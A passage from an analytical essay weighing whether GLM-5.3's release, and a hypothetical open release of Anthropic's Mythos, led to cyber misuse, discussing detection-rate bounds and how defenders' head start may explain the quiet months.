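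In early autumn he went further. GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

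A wave of critical software flaws followed, including ones in PHP and GitLab, which some people called "Black October". In his new essay, Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for what is coming, and he expects an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To exploit the one that Epoch AI found, a hacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious website.

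The month without a known case is not strong evidence that misuse was rare. If outsiders detect one misuse in five, such a month is compatible with an average of up to 15 misuses a month, by the same 3/(*dT*) bound as before. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, because defenders, who want flaws to come to light, did much of the searching. The disclosures therefore don't show that attackers were using GLM-5.3.

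GLM-5.3's release also doesn't reliably show what would have happened if Mythos had been open in April. By August, Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to look for flaws for about four months and had found thousands, and many of the easiest targets may already have been repaired. With an open release in April, attackers would have gotten Mythos on the same day as defenders. If little happened after GLM-5.3 came out, one possible reason is that the delay gave defenders time to make repairs.
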